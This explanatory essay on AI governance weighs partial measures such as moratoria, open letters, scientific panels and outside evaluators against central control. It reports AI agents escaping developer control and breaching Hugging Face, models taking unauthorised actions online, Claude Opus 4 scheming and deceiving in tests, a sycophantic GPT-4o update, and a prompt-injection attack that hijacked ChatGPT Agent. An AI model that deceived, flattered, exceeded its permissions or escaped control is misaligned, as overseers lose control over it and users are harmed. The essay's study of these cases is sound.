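Biologists have managed a joint pause. By 1973 they could join DNA from different species, and some worried that doing so might make a harmless laboratory bacterium dangerous. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist whose laboratory had built one of the first combined DNA molecules, gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included James Watson and David Baltimore. In a letter published in *Science* on July 26, they asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, until an international conference had assessed the risks.

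Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium. But according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it, and it was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

The conference brought about 150 scientists, as well as lawyers, officials and reporters, to Asilomar, California, in February 1975. It concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines, over the objections of some prominent participants. Scientists would match their precautions to each experiment's estimated risk, using more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They would still put off the most dangerous experiments. The general pause had lasted about seven months, and the NIH guidelines followed in 1976.

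*Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists had run hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments since the 1974 pause without any documented hazard to public health. Nobody had good data on the risks in 1974, and the pause delayed biologists by a few months while they worked out what precautions to take. That makes it a weaker example of needless alarm than critics of an AI pause might suggest.

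### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Recombinant DNA research was a small field in 1974. Eleven people signed the letter calling for a pause on some experiments, and a single conference could include many of the scientists able to do them. AI research employs far more people, but only a few companies can train a frontier model, probably fewer than the number of laboratories represented at Asilomar, so a pause at the frontier would need fewer parties to agree. But these companies have investors and customers, so agreeing could be harder for them than for a professor, who can give up an experiment without asking a board.

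Most of the funding was public, so scientists who ignored their colleagues risked upsetting the agency that paid them. But *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one of the experiments that caused the alarm also encouraged commercial ambitions. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the work of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, both of whom had signed Berg's letter. The moratorium held, but the sums at stake were tiny compared with those in AI. Berg gives economic self-interest as one reason to doubt that another Asilomar would succeed.

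The moratorium may have worked mainly because biologists' methods were visible. They wanted to publish, and a paper would have revealed any breach. A scientist could have done a forbidden experiment secretly, but would have got little credit for it. An AI company, however, can profit from a model without publishing anything about it.

Berg also credits the scientists with raising the issue themselves, before anyone accused them and before an entrenched opposition had formed. Reporters made up more than a tenth of the participants, which helped the public trust the result. AI researchers also raised the alarm themselves, but that was years ago, and opponents of a pause have had plenty of time to organise.

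Biologists also had a selfish reason to agree, since they feared legislators would otherwise write the rules. AI companies have some of the same incentive whenever Congress looks likely to act.

### What AI's open letters achieved

AI researchers have written many open letters, but none has produced a moratorium.

| Letter | Request | Signatures | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | That all laboratories stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 | Companies carried on |
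| Extinction statement, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | More than 350 at first, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Britain hosted the first AI safety summit that November |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | More than 50,000 by the end of 2025, and 134,015 by mid-2026 | The United States has passed no such ban |

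The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed it. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated a new AI company, xAI. This was consistent with the text, which asked laboratories to stop together and did not commit any signatory to stopping alone. Most signatories had no frontier model to pause. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, were putting off experiments they could have done themselves, and asking others to do the same.

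The heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement, probably because they didn't have to give anything up to do so. The statement may have helped put AI risk on governments' agenda, though many other things were also doing so in 2023.

The Future of Life Institute also organised the superintelligence statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. That breadth could persuade politicians that a ban would be popular, but it puts much less pressure on laboratories, because they don't need the signatories for their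 work.

Letters seem to work better when they go to someone who can grant the request. In their September 2026 letter, the evaluators asked for particular contract terms, and one of them, editorial control, appeared in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI two months later. Team Human asks people who sign *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, its public statement calling for a global slowdown, for a postal code so that it can send each American's signature to the right member of Congress.

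### Three scientific panels

Governments have also set up panels of scientists that report to them regularly. The oldest writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit. Bengio chairs the panel, and about 100 experts summarise the evidence on what AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not oblige anyone to act.

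The European Union's scientific panel has more power. Its 60 members, appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms, advise the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal test for systemic risk.

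An alert requires a simple majority, which is 31 votes. The detailed rules, which Springlex (2025) reproduces, set this threshold because of how an alert could affect the company. After an alert, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and ask for changes, and the experts may carry out the evaluation themselves. But under the law, the Commission "may" act and doesn't have to, so it could receive an alert and do nothing.

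artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes a milder power. With the support of a third of the members, or 20 people, the panel can ask the AI Office to request information from a company. The AI Office can refuse.

The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models that had escaped their developers' control, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the requests covered every case in which a model had broken containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission's account mentions no alert, so the panel had apparently not issued one by late November. It may not need to while the AI Office is already investigating. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face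 first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

The questions go well beyond the seven that METR agreed with OpenAI. However, the public may not see the answers, because the experts have signed confidentiality declarations. The European Commission's list of members includes Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research. Both have first-hand knowledge of the companies, but they would have good reason to recuse themselves from a vote on OpenAI because their organisations depend on it for access.

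The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions and no power to demand records from a company. It published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for their first global dialogue on AI governance. In September it published a brief on the Hugging Face breach. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's argument that OpenAI's agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The panel gave every government the same account of the breach less than a month after METR's report, but no government has to respond.

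The UN panel has also faced criticism over its independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close links between the panel and donors who financed the companies it assessed. The same people also serve on several panels. Bengio chairs the international report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one, so governments should not count agreement among the three as three independent judgements.

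### When do governments listen to experts?

The political scientist Peter Haas gave an influential answer in a 1992 article on what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Haas thought governments turn to them when a problem is new and technical and leaders don't know which policy would serve their interests. Experts gain more lasting influence if they take jobs inside government.

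The usual example of researchers acting together is the effort to protect the ozone layer. Atmospheric scientists agreed on how certain industrial gases destroyed ozone, could measure the damage, and wanted governments to restrict the gases. Governments did so in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It helped that few companies made the gases and that substitutes were feasible.

Expert agreement isn't always enough to produce collective action. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels can prompt such action if they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. He cites climate change as an example, but it seems a doubtful success because global emissions have risen a good deal since the UN's climate panel first reported in 1990.

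AI experts meet only some of Haas's conditions. Governments are uncertain about AI, but so are the experts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually and that governments should concentrate on making it resilient, whereas many who signed the superintelligence statement want a ban. These groups disagree about what would cause a disaster as well as about policy, and no measurement comparable to the ozone readings has settled the argument. The UN panel warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

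Experts can act together without agreeing on everything. People who put the chance of extinction at 10% and people who put it near zero can both want companies to report serious incidents. Panels will probably have more influence if they start with requests that both groups support.

### Competition law and rival states

Companies that agreed to pause AI development together could break the law. American and European competition rules generally forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a safety motive may not be a valid defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. Academics who agree not to do dangerous experiments face less legal risk, because they mostly don't sell competing products.

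American law protects companies that jointly ask the government to act, and *Pacing the Frontier* was such a request. Schulman would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The laboratories could probably do this design work without legal risk, but would want official clearance before using the results to delay a product.

Scientists have even less control over rival states. The 1974 moratorium covered only open science. In the same decade, the Soviet Union built up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons, and Western biologists knew nothing about it. A government that suspects its rival of running a secret AI programme has a reason to keep its own researchers working.

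Scientists from rival countries can agree on limits for AI. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others signed a statement proposing red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The signatories were not negotiating for their governments, which made agreement easier but meant they could not promise that any government would enforce the red lines.

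## Do these measures give researchers real influence, or is central control needed?

Outside researchers influence a developer when their findings or demands lead it to do something it would not otherwise have done. Thanking evaluators in a blog post does not by itself show influence, nor does making a change the company had already planned. The evidence is indirect because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the researchers. A quick response that names the finding is a good sign. A comparison with similar companies that faced no outside scrutiny is better evidence, but such comparisons are rare.

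It also matters how much the company gives up. From cheapest to most expensive, a developer might:

1. correct a report;
2. improve a test, or search more widely for problems;
3. fix a flaw;
4. withdraw or restrict a product that people already use;
5. delay or cancel a model before release.

### Corrected reports and better tests

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented attempts to correct a developer's account of its own models. The first, published in October 2025, reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025). Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels.

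A later review shows how such corrections happen. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people did not at first answer "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them, concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, and reported that no participant believed the model met it.

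According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR sent Anthropic its objections in March and published two versions of the review in May. The second version leaves out this objection because METR expected Anthropic to correct the passage. An expected correction is weaker evidence of influence than a published one, but Anthropic would have had little reason to revisit the sentence if nobody outside the company had seen the survey's details. METR (2026) had treated a report on sabotage by the same model similarly, reviewing both the February version and a revision Anthropic sent it on March 3.

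METR's deeper criticisms appear in both versions of its review. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. The survey's opening line said that Anthropic would use the answers to help rule the danger in or out. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. In its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because people had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. METR could point out a miscounted answer, but it could not make Anthropic run a better survey.

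An evaluator can also correct the public record without the company's help. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. This informed the public, but it counts as influence over Anthropic only if the company writes its next report differently.

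Sometimes the prospect of outside review is enough to lead a developer to a problem it had missed. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts after OpenAI's breach found three similar cases. In August, its staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR when they noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth case, which Anthropic found before METR had examined anything (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It might have found the missing set eventually, but it had already published its results and had no obvious reason to check again.

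Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous someone else could make it, and asked outside assessors to review the method. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that the assessors' feedback changed the final procedure. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the rest. Few developers answer criticism point by point, and the published reasons let other researchers judge whether OpenAI had good grounds for refusing.

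### Fixed flaws

In July 2025, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. When the testers combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijack the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

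Britain's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI for longer, testing its safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. The institute had access to prototypes, "helpful-only" models and the reasoning of the company's monitoring software, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement of bans and the training of its filters, and the institute then attacked the new version. By the end, a successful attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms.

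Both cases pass the test fairly easily. OpenAI would have wanted to fix these flaws whoever found them, but it evidently hadn't found them itself. This version of events is OpenAI's own, and companies choose which successes to publicise. OpenAI also had good reason to cooperate, since customers don't want a product that lets strangers take over their accounts.

An older case allows a comparison between companies. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*, tested how well three companies' software classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The software did worst on darker-skinned women. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, adding two companies that the first audit had not named, and they published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

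| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions with far fewer errors, while Amazon's error rate was close to the original rates of IBM and Face++. The audit very probably prompted these improvements, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from an even worse position. The named companies could also have tuned their software to this particular set of photographs. Still, researchers with ordinary customer access got three companies to improve a product within months. The companies gave up very little, since their customers also wanted more accurate software.

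### Withdrawn products and delayed models

Outsiders have occasionally got a product withdrawn. In April 2025, OpenAI began to remove an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, three days after releasing it, because users complained that it flattered them and agreed with nearly everything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some of its own testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because the measurements looked good. However, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and an evaluator who found the same problem would have had much less influence. Users don't always favour caution, either. That August, after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, they pressed the company to bring it back.

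Cases of outside researchers delaying a frontier model's release are much harder to find. Apollo Research came close in May 2025. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic against deploying that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version that it said no longer had the problem. But Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so it would probably have retrained the model anyway.

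In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it thought the model, which had become more persistent at its tasks, was too likely to take unauthorised actions. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) also credits internal testing, but describes the release as cancelled rather than delayed. The decision is good evidence that employees can stop a release, at least when their chief executive is publicly calling for a slowdown.

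On November 30, Anthropic announced a six-week delay of its latest frontier model to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Dario Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". METR's team was already working inside Anthropic and may have influenced the decision, but under Amodei's stated condition, Anthropic itself would judge whether its progress was sufficient.

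*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both companies also slowed some training after the summer's incidents. Outsiders had some part in this. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and in August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses that incident alongside the three that Anthropic found itself, so we cannot tell how much the institute's report added.

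No public case from 2025 or 2026 clearly shows that outside researchers' findings delayed, limited or stopped the training or first release of a frontier model. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it used export controls, which no evaluator has the power to impose.

### How often do companies respond?

Individual cases can mislead, because everyone involved has a reason to publicise the successful ones. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, reviews 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings about frontier models in those reports, 179 met the paper's criteria for a significant risk. In 154 of these cases (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate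 response that it credited to the finding.

The other 25 cases are 14% of the total, but the true rate of influence could be much higher or lower. If companies quietly fixed another 50 of the problems, it would be 42%. If half of the 25 credited responses would have happened anyway, it would be 7%. Companies have reason to fix problems quietly, because announcing a repair reveals the flaw. But then outsiders can't check that the repair works, and the next researcher doesn't know whether the problem still exists.

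Governments responded only slightly more often. The researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### The case that partial measures are too weak

Companies are most responsive when a change demands little of them or helps to sell the product. Critics of partial measures say this is what to expect from a competitive market. A developer that delays a model gives its rivals time to catch up, and six weeks is a large part of a lead measured in months. Anthropic called for federal pauses on AI training alongside its own delay, which suggests that it doesn't trust other developers to hold back voluntarily. Olson reports that in September Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google endorsed a potential pause. Two months earlier, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) had described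 leading companies quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols.

Companies can also take back access. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in early 2023, then seems to have had no special access to new models for about a year. Contracts can restrict assessors nearly as much as a refusal of access. The terms OpenAI published in November 2025 treated the contract and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and required assessors to get written approval before publishing. These terms have since improved. The companies had no right to approve the text of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an industry-wide pilot assessment. But METR acknowledges that even this pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

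Many findings arrive too late to affect a decision. METR's review of the February report appeared months after Opus 4.6 went on sale, and it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had. The review of Anthropic's August report came out on November 5, 113 days after the date on which it assessed the models. Brundage and colleagues add that companies often update a system without giving outsiders a chance to reassess it. In September, OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess models during training, which was meant to help with this. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI named no partner and set no terms.

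A weak audit may also be worse than none, because people take more risks with a model that has passed. Suppose a share p of models is dangerous, each dangerous model would do harm H, and an audit catches a share s of them. Without the audit, the expected harm per model is p × H. With it, the company keeps the dangerous models it catches off the market but uses those that pass k times as heavily, so the expected harm is:

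p × (1 − s) × k × H.

If the audit catches a share s of dangerous models, it makes things worse when use of the models that pass grows by a factor k greater than 1/(1 − s). If it catches half of the dangerous models, doubling the use of those that pass cancels the whole benefit. If it catches 90%, use would have to rise tenfold to cancel it.

Nobody knows what share of problems an audit for loss of control would catch. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, thinks the science doesn't yet support the way people talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't yet make claims about risk precise enough to prove or disprove, and a model that does well on a safety benchmark may only have learned to do well on benchmarks. System cards can also make outside testing look more extensive than it is. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that companies had themselves carried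 out 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards.

Certification has given false comfort in other industries. In August 2012 an Italian firm certified the working conditions at a clothing factory in Karachi. Three weeks later the factory burned down, killing more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. The certificate had reassured buyers who might otherwise have asked more questions.

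*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* takes this objection further. It argues that when experts warn of extinction but can't agree on how likely it is or how to prevent it, companies should have to show that their models are safe. It objects that evaluations reverse this burden of proof by letting a company continue until somebody proves danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* accepts that assessment can help, but warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. The objection about the burden of proof applies mainly to evaluations that replace a legal duty to prove safety. Most places have no such duty for frontier models, so abolishing the evaluations would leave companies with even less to prove.

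Supporters of central control can point to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In December 1960, a doctor reported in a letter to the *British Medical Journal* that the drug seemed to damage patients' nerves. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing it for the US Food and Drug Administration, read the letter and demanded more evidence from the company. She kept refusing approval until the birth defects came to light, and the United States had very few cases. The outside doctor's finding mattered because it reached an official who could block the drug. No official with similar power read the 154 findings from Casper and his colleagues.

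### The case against central control

An authority that could direct or halt all AI development would be extremely powerful, and might be tempted to keep the best systems for itself. The technology investor Gavin Baker wrote of Amodei's proposals in September, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." Baker was objecting to rules that could favour Anthropic, but the same worry applies to a state. If one government ran the only frontier project, its citizens would have no comparable AI to check its claims with, and might have little means of resisting it.

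Companies might also capture the authority. They know more about their models than any official, can hire the officials later, and care far more about the details of the rules than voters do. The White House adviser David Sacks calls the push for oversight an attempt at such capture. Olson adds that controls could lead to restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which many American companies use because they are cheap. A rule sincerely meant to improve safety could therefore remove much of the leading developers' competition.

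Central control does not guarantee transparency either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration withheld key documents on the framework even after a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project. By contrast, a company that hides its test results has rivals and regulators who may expose it.

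The gravest danger of central control may be a mistake that nobody is in a position to correct. In 1948 the Soviet authorities, with Stalin's support, effectively banned genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes existed. Soviet biologists lost their jobs for disagreeing, and some had already died in prison. The doctrine survived until the mid-1960s, long after geneticists elsewhere had overwhelming evidence against it. Those geneticists could continue their work because no single authority controlled biology worldwide.

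The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic argument against directing science from the centre in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined people assembling a huge jigsaw. They work fastest if they can all see the puzzle, because each helper notices when someone else fits a piece and looks for what can go next. If one person gave all the orders, the group could achieve little more than that person could alone. Polanyi thought science also maintains its standards without central direction. No scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge the fields near their own, and these areas of judgment overlap to cover all of science.

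This is a strong argument against putting one agency in charge of AI safety research, where nobody knows which approach will work. It is a much weaker defence of the present arrangement, because Polanyi's helpers have to see the puzzle, and frontier developers keep their work from one another. Anyone who accepts his argument should want companies to publish more. A helper who misplaces a jigsaw piece can also take it out again. Polanyi was explaining how scientists make discoveries, not how to handle an experiment that endangers people outside the laboratory.

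Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage shared resources without a central authority or private ownership. One of the cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is a fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers had fought over the best sites. They listed the sites, drew lots for them each September, and moved along by one site every day so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The rule took almost no effort to enforce, because the fisher whose turn it was would be there to notice anyone who took the wrong site.

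AI developers can't watch one another like this, because a company can't see a rival's training run. A developer that cheats might also do irreparable damage, whereas a fisher who cheats takes a day's catch. AI development lacks conditions that Ostrom found in long-lasting arrangements, which tend to have monitors who answer to the users, penalties that start small and increase, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Embedded evaluators are a first attempt at monitoring, but they still answer in part to the company they monitor.

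Ostrom favoured many centres of authority at different scales, each with some independence. In her earlier research on American police, small and medium-sized departments were better than large ones at patrolling neighbourhoods, but larger organisations were better at running crime laboratories. For AI, this suggests leaving research on bias or interpretability to many competing groups, while any limit on frontier training would have to cover every company able to exceed it.

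Having several authorities is useful even where one could do the job. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, European regulators followed a day later, and the US regulator grounded it only on March 13. If the whole world had relied on the US regulator, the planes would have flown for longer.

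These arguments are strongest against a single project or an agency that directs research, and weaker against licensing. Medicines regulators can stop a company from selling a drug, but they don't tell biologists what to study, and a drug refused in one country may be approved in another. A licensing authority could still be captured or make mistakes, so it would need to publish its reasons, allow appeals and let outsiders examine its evidence. It would then depend on many of the partial measures that some supporters of licensing consider too weak.

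### Do partial measures lead to stronger rules or delay them?

Many people support partial measures as a first step. A legislature can't write a sensible licensing law until somebody knows which tests predict danger, how much access an inspector needs and what counts as a serious incident. Evaluators and voluntary disclosures are producing some of that knowledge, and evaluation work is training people a regulator could later hire. Such measures can become law, as they did when California turned companies' voluntary safety frameworks into legal obligations.

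Sceptics reply that the first step may prevent further ones, because a company that has invited evaluators in can tell lawmakers that the problem is in hand. The chemical industry offers some evidence. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the Canadian chemical producers' association created Responsible Care, a voluntary programme with its own safety and environmental codes. The American industry association adopted it in 1988. In 2000 the economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported that its American members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so a company could benefit from the reputation of membership without following the codes.

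In the same year, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that companies had cut toxic emissions more in American states where the threat of regulation was stronger, apparently to head off a law. That supports the sceptics on motives but not entirely on results, because emissions did fall. It also suggests that voluntary measures work best while lawmakers are seriously considering compulsory ones, and that companies may lose interest once the threat passes.

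Whether a partial measure leads to stronger ones probably depends on its design. If it produces a public record, lawmakers can use that later, whereas private assurances mostly help the company. Renewal dates would also help, since everyone involved would have to decide whether an agreement was good enough when it expired. OpenAI published a reply to its gpt-oss assessors, and it would be easy to make such replies compulsory. Casper and his colleagues want formal duties of this kind, with someone to verify that the company has done what it said.

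The US National Transportation Safety Board already works somewhat like this. It investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't order anyone to follow them. The transport secretary must respond within 90 days to recommendations made to the department and give reasons for any refusal. Across all recipients, about four fifths of the board's recommendations have historically led to action. Part of that success comes from regulators, which can ground an aircraft or make the board's recommendations compulsory. An AI investigator without such a regulator would have to rely on the company's goodwill and on bad publicity.
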